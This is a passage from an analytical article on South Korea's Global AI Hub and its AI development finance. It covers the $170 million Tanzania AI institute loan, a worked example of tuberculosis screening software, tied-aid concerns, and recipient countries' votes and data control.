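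Korea's earlier record with the bank gives some idea of what to expect. Since 2006, Korea has put $132.8 million into a trust fund there, or about $6.6 million a year. The bank says about $50 million of that helped finance more than 40 projects worth over $6 billion. Korea's share was less than 1 percent of the total, so other funders deserve most of the credit, but a small grant for a feasibility study can decide whether a large project happens.

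Lee Hyoung-il, Koo's successor as finance minister, made the October pledge. On October 20, a day after the science minister said the Global AI Hub would launch soon (박), Lee told a World Bank summit in Seoul that Korea wanted a global "AI basic society" that left no country behind. He said Korea was working with six development banks on a hub to bring their AI centres together, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). Five banks had joined the May declaration, and the sixth is probably the African Development Bank.

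### The loan to Tanzania

Korea's offer of an AI institute in Dodoma, Tanzania's capital, is the easiest to check because it has a price and a location. According to Whitehead (2026), in *South Korea Lends Tanzania $170m for AI Institute*, Korea approved the $170 million loan in August as the first AI project of its Economic Development Cooperation Fund, which makes cheap loans to developing countries. The institute would train specialists in AI, robotics and data analysis. On November 5, Lameck (2026) reported in *Tanzania moves to establish DTI College to advance digital technology profession* that it had yet to be set up and would cost more than 441 billion Tanzanian shillings, roughly the size of the loan.

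Tanzania must repay the loan, but a low-interest loan is partly a gift. For example, Korea might charge no interest and let Tanzania repay in 30 equal yearly instalments, starting in the eleventh year. If money today is worth 5 percent more than the same amount a year later, those repayments would be worth about $53 million now, so Korea would in effect be giving away about two-thirds of the loan. These terms are illustrative, and the real ones may be less generous.

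The institute may not be funded with new money either. In September the two governments agreed to speed up the $2.5 billion that Korea committed to Tanzania from the same fund in 2024, according to Daily News' *TZ, Korea fasttrack development projects* (2026). If the institute is part of that commitment, Korea has directed about 7 percent of it towards AI. This could still be a good use of the money, but it would be more a change of purpose than an increase in help.

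### From a request to a working tool

An example makes it easier to judge Koo's plan to link the hub to development-bank finance. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants to find more people with tuberculosis. Many rural clinics could use a portable X-ray machine, but few have a doctor trained to read the images. Software can read them first, and the WHO has recommended it for screening adults since 2021. The costs and division of work below are invented.

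The ministry would take its request to the WHO's office in Tanzania, which would pass it to the hub. A trial in ten clinics, at $30,000 each, would cost $300,000. The hub could pay for it from its own budget, or the World Bank's Songdo centre could give a grant if the Bank already had a suitable health loan in Tanzania.

Engineers at the hub would then adapt existing software. They could use a Korean product, since the Seoul company Lunit makes one of the programs that the WHO reviewed before its 2021 recommendation. They might also choose a foreign product or a free one.

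Someone other than Lunit should check the software, because Lunit would profit from a good result. The WHO and Tanzania's medicines regulator could compare the software's readings with laboratory tests on several thousand Tanzanian patients, and Lunit could supply technical information. Software that works well in Seoul might mistake scars from old infections for active disease and send many healthy people for tests they don't need.

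If the software passed, the ministry might want it in 500 clinics, which would cost $15 million. The World Bank, the African Development Bank or Korea's loan fund could lend the money. The ministry would run the system, perhaps with technicians from the Dodoma institute. It would also have to pay $3,000 per clinic each year for licences, repairs and internet access. That comes to $1.5 million a year, so after ten years the ministry would have spent as much on running the system as it had borrowed to install it.

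The move from trial to loan looks like the weak point. Korea's science ministry leads the work on the Global AI Hub, while its finance ministry leads the talks with the banks. Unless the two ministries agree on common tests and paperwork, Tanzania might have to repeat for a bank the proof it had already given the UN.

### Public good or export policy?

Korean officials speak openly of both public benefit and Korean leadership in AI. An official in Cha Ji-ho's office told Asia Business Daily that treating AI as a basic social good "was perfectly aligned with the UN's philosophy". The official was explaining why the bid succeeded, so the remark is weak evidence of how much the idea will guide the hub. In the same article, Cha said that Korea would lead the AI transformation of services such as health care and education. In many developing countries, the government is the main buyer in both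 fields, and it would be more likely to trust a Korean product that UN agencies already used.

Raw materials also come up often. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook told African ministers that their continent was a market of 1.5 billion people with important minerals, The Korea Herald reported. *Korea Eximbank expands Africa financing in AI, critical minerals* (Choi, 2026), published in the same newspaper the next day, describes a pact between the Export-Import Bank of Korea and the African Development Bank that covers AI, critical minerals and environmental projects. Critical minerals are also one of the five priorities in Korea's partnership with the Inter-American Development Bank, whose region has about two-thirds of the world's lithium reserves.

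Breeze in Busan came close to direct criticism in March, when it wrote that hosting UN work "is not an industrial reward". It argued that the UN was unlikely to trust a country whose case rested only on strong companies or advanced chips, but thought Korea had a better case.

Ould Tah had a different worry, telling the Seoul conference that "Africa must not simply consume imported technologies." At a press conference with Koo, he added that Africa did not want to remain a supplier of raw materials and hoped to process its minerals itself, according to allAfrica's *South Korea, Africa Pledge Deeper Ai Partnership to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026). He also urged Korean companies to invest and offered them help with the risks.

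Koo replied that Korea would help countries develop AI according to their own priorities, which left them free to work with other partners. Lee Hyoung-il pointed out in October that Korea had once received aid and knew how technology could transform a poor economy. The commercial motive also has a practical defence, since a company hoping for future sales has a reason to keep its software working after the ceremony.

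That defence is convincing only if the recipient can buy from somebody else. Donors sometimes require borrowers to buy from the donor country's companies, and the OECD has estimated that this raises costs by 15 to 30 percent. Korea has often attached such conditions to its development loans, but it is unclear whether it did so for the Dodoma institute. If it did, and the estimate holds, between $22 million and $39 million of the $170 million would be extra cost. Korea could answer much of the criticism by publishing the contracts.

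Korea could also show that AI funding is not replacing other aid. In April, UNICEF asked Korea to restore flexible humanitarian funding, which implies that Korea had cut it. It is unclear how Korea's total aid changed in 2026, but a loan for an AI institute cannot replace a grant that UNICEF can spend on food after a flood.

### Who gets a vote?

Since Korea was to negotiate the hub's governance with the UN agencies, developing countries would have influence mainly as members of those agencies. In the WHO's assembly, for instance, each country has one vote and most members are developing countries. But the assembly would be very slow to decide which tool a team in Korea should build next.

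Their position in the regional banks is stronger. African countries hold about 60 percent of the votes in the African Development Bank, and Latin American and Caribbean countries hold just over half in the Inter-American Development Bank, where Korea has a stake of only 0.004 percent. Korea's influence there comes from the extra money it gives for particular purposes, such as the $20 million in grants. A bank can refuse a donor's project, but it has little reason to turn down a grant.

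In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were not part of any of them. Korea could avoid repeating this exclusion by giving recipient governments seats on the hub's board and a vote on its projects. UNDP's Rome hub, which focuses on African companies (UNDP), offers another model, though companies and governments may want different things.

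A vote would matter most for decisions about data. If the Korea-Africa hub copied African health records to servers in Korea, it would add to the 80 percent that Obono Angüe complained about. Engineers could instead send a model to a hospital's computers, train it there and bring back only the updated model. This is slower and requires decent computers at the hospital, and the updated model can still reveal something about the patients. African governments might still prefer this method, and they would need to tell Korea so before Korea designs the system.
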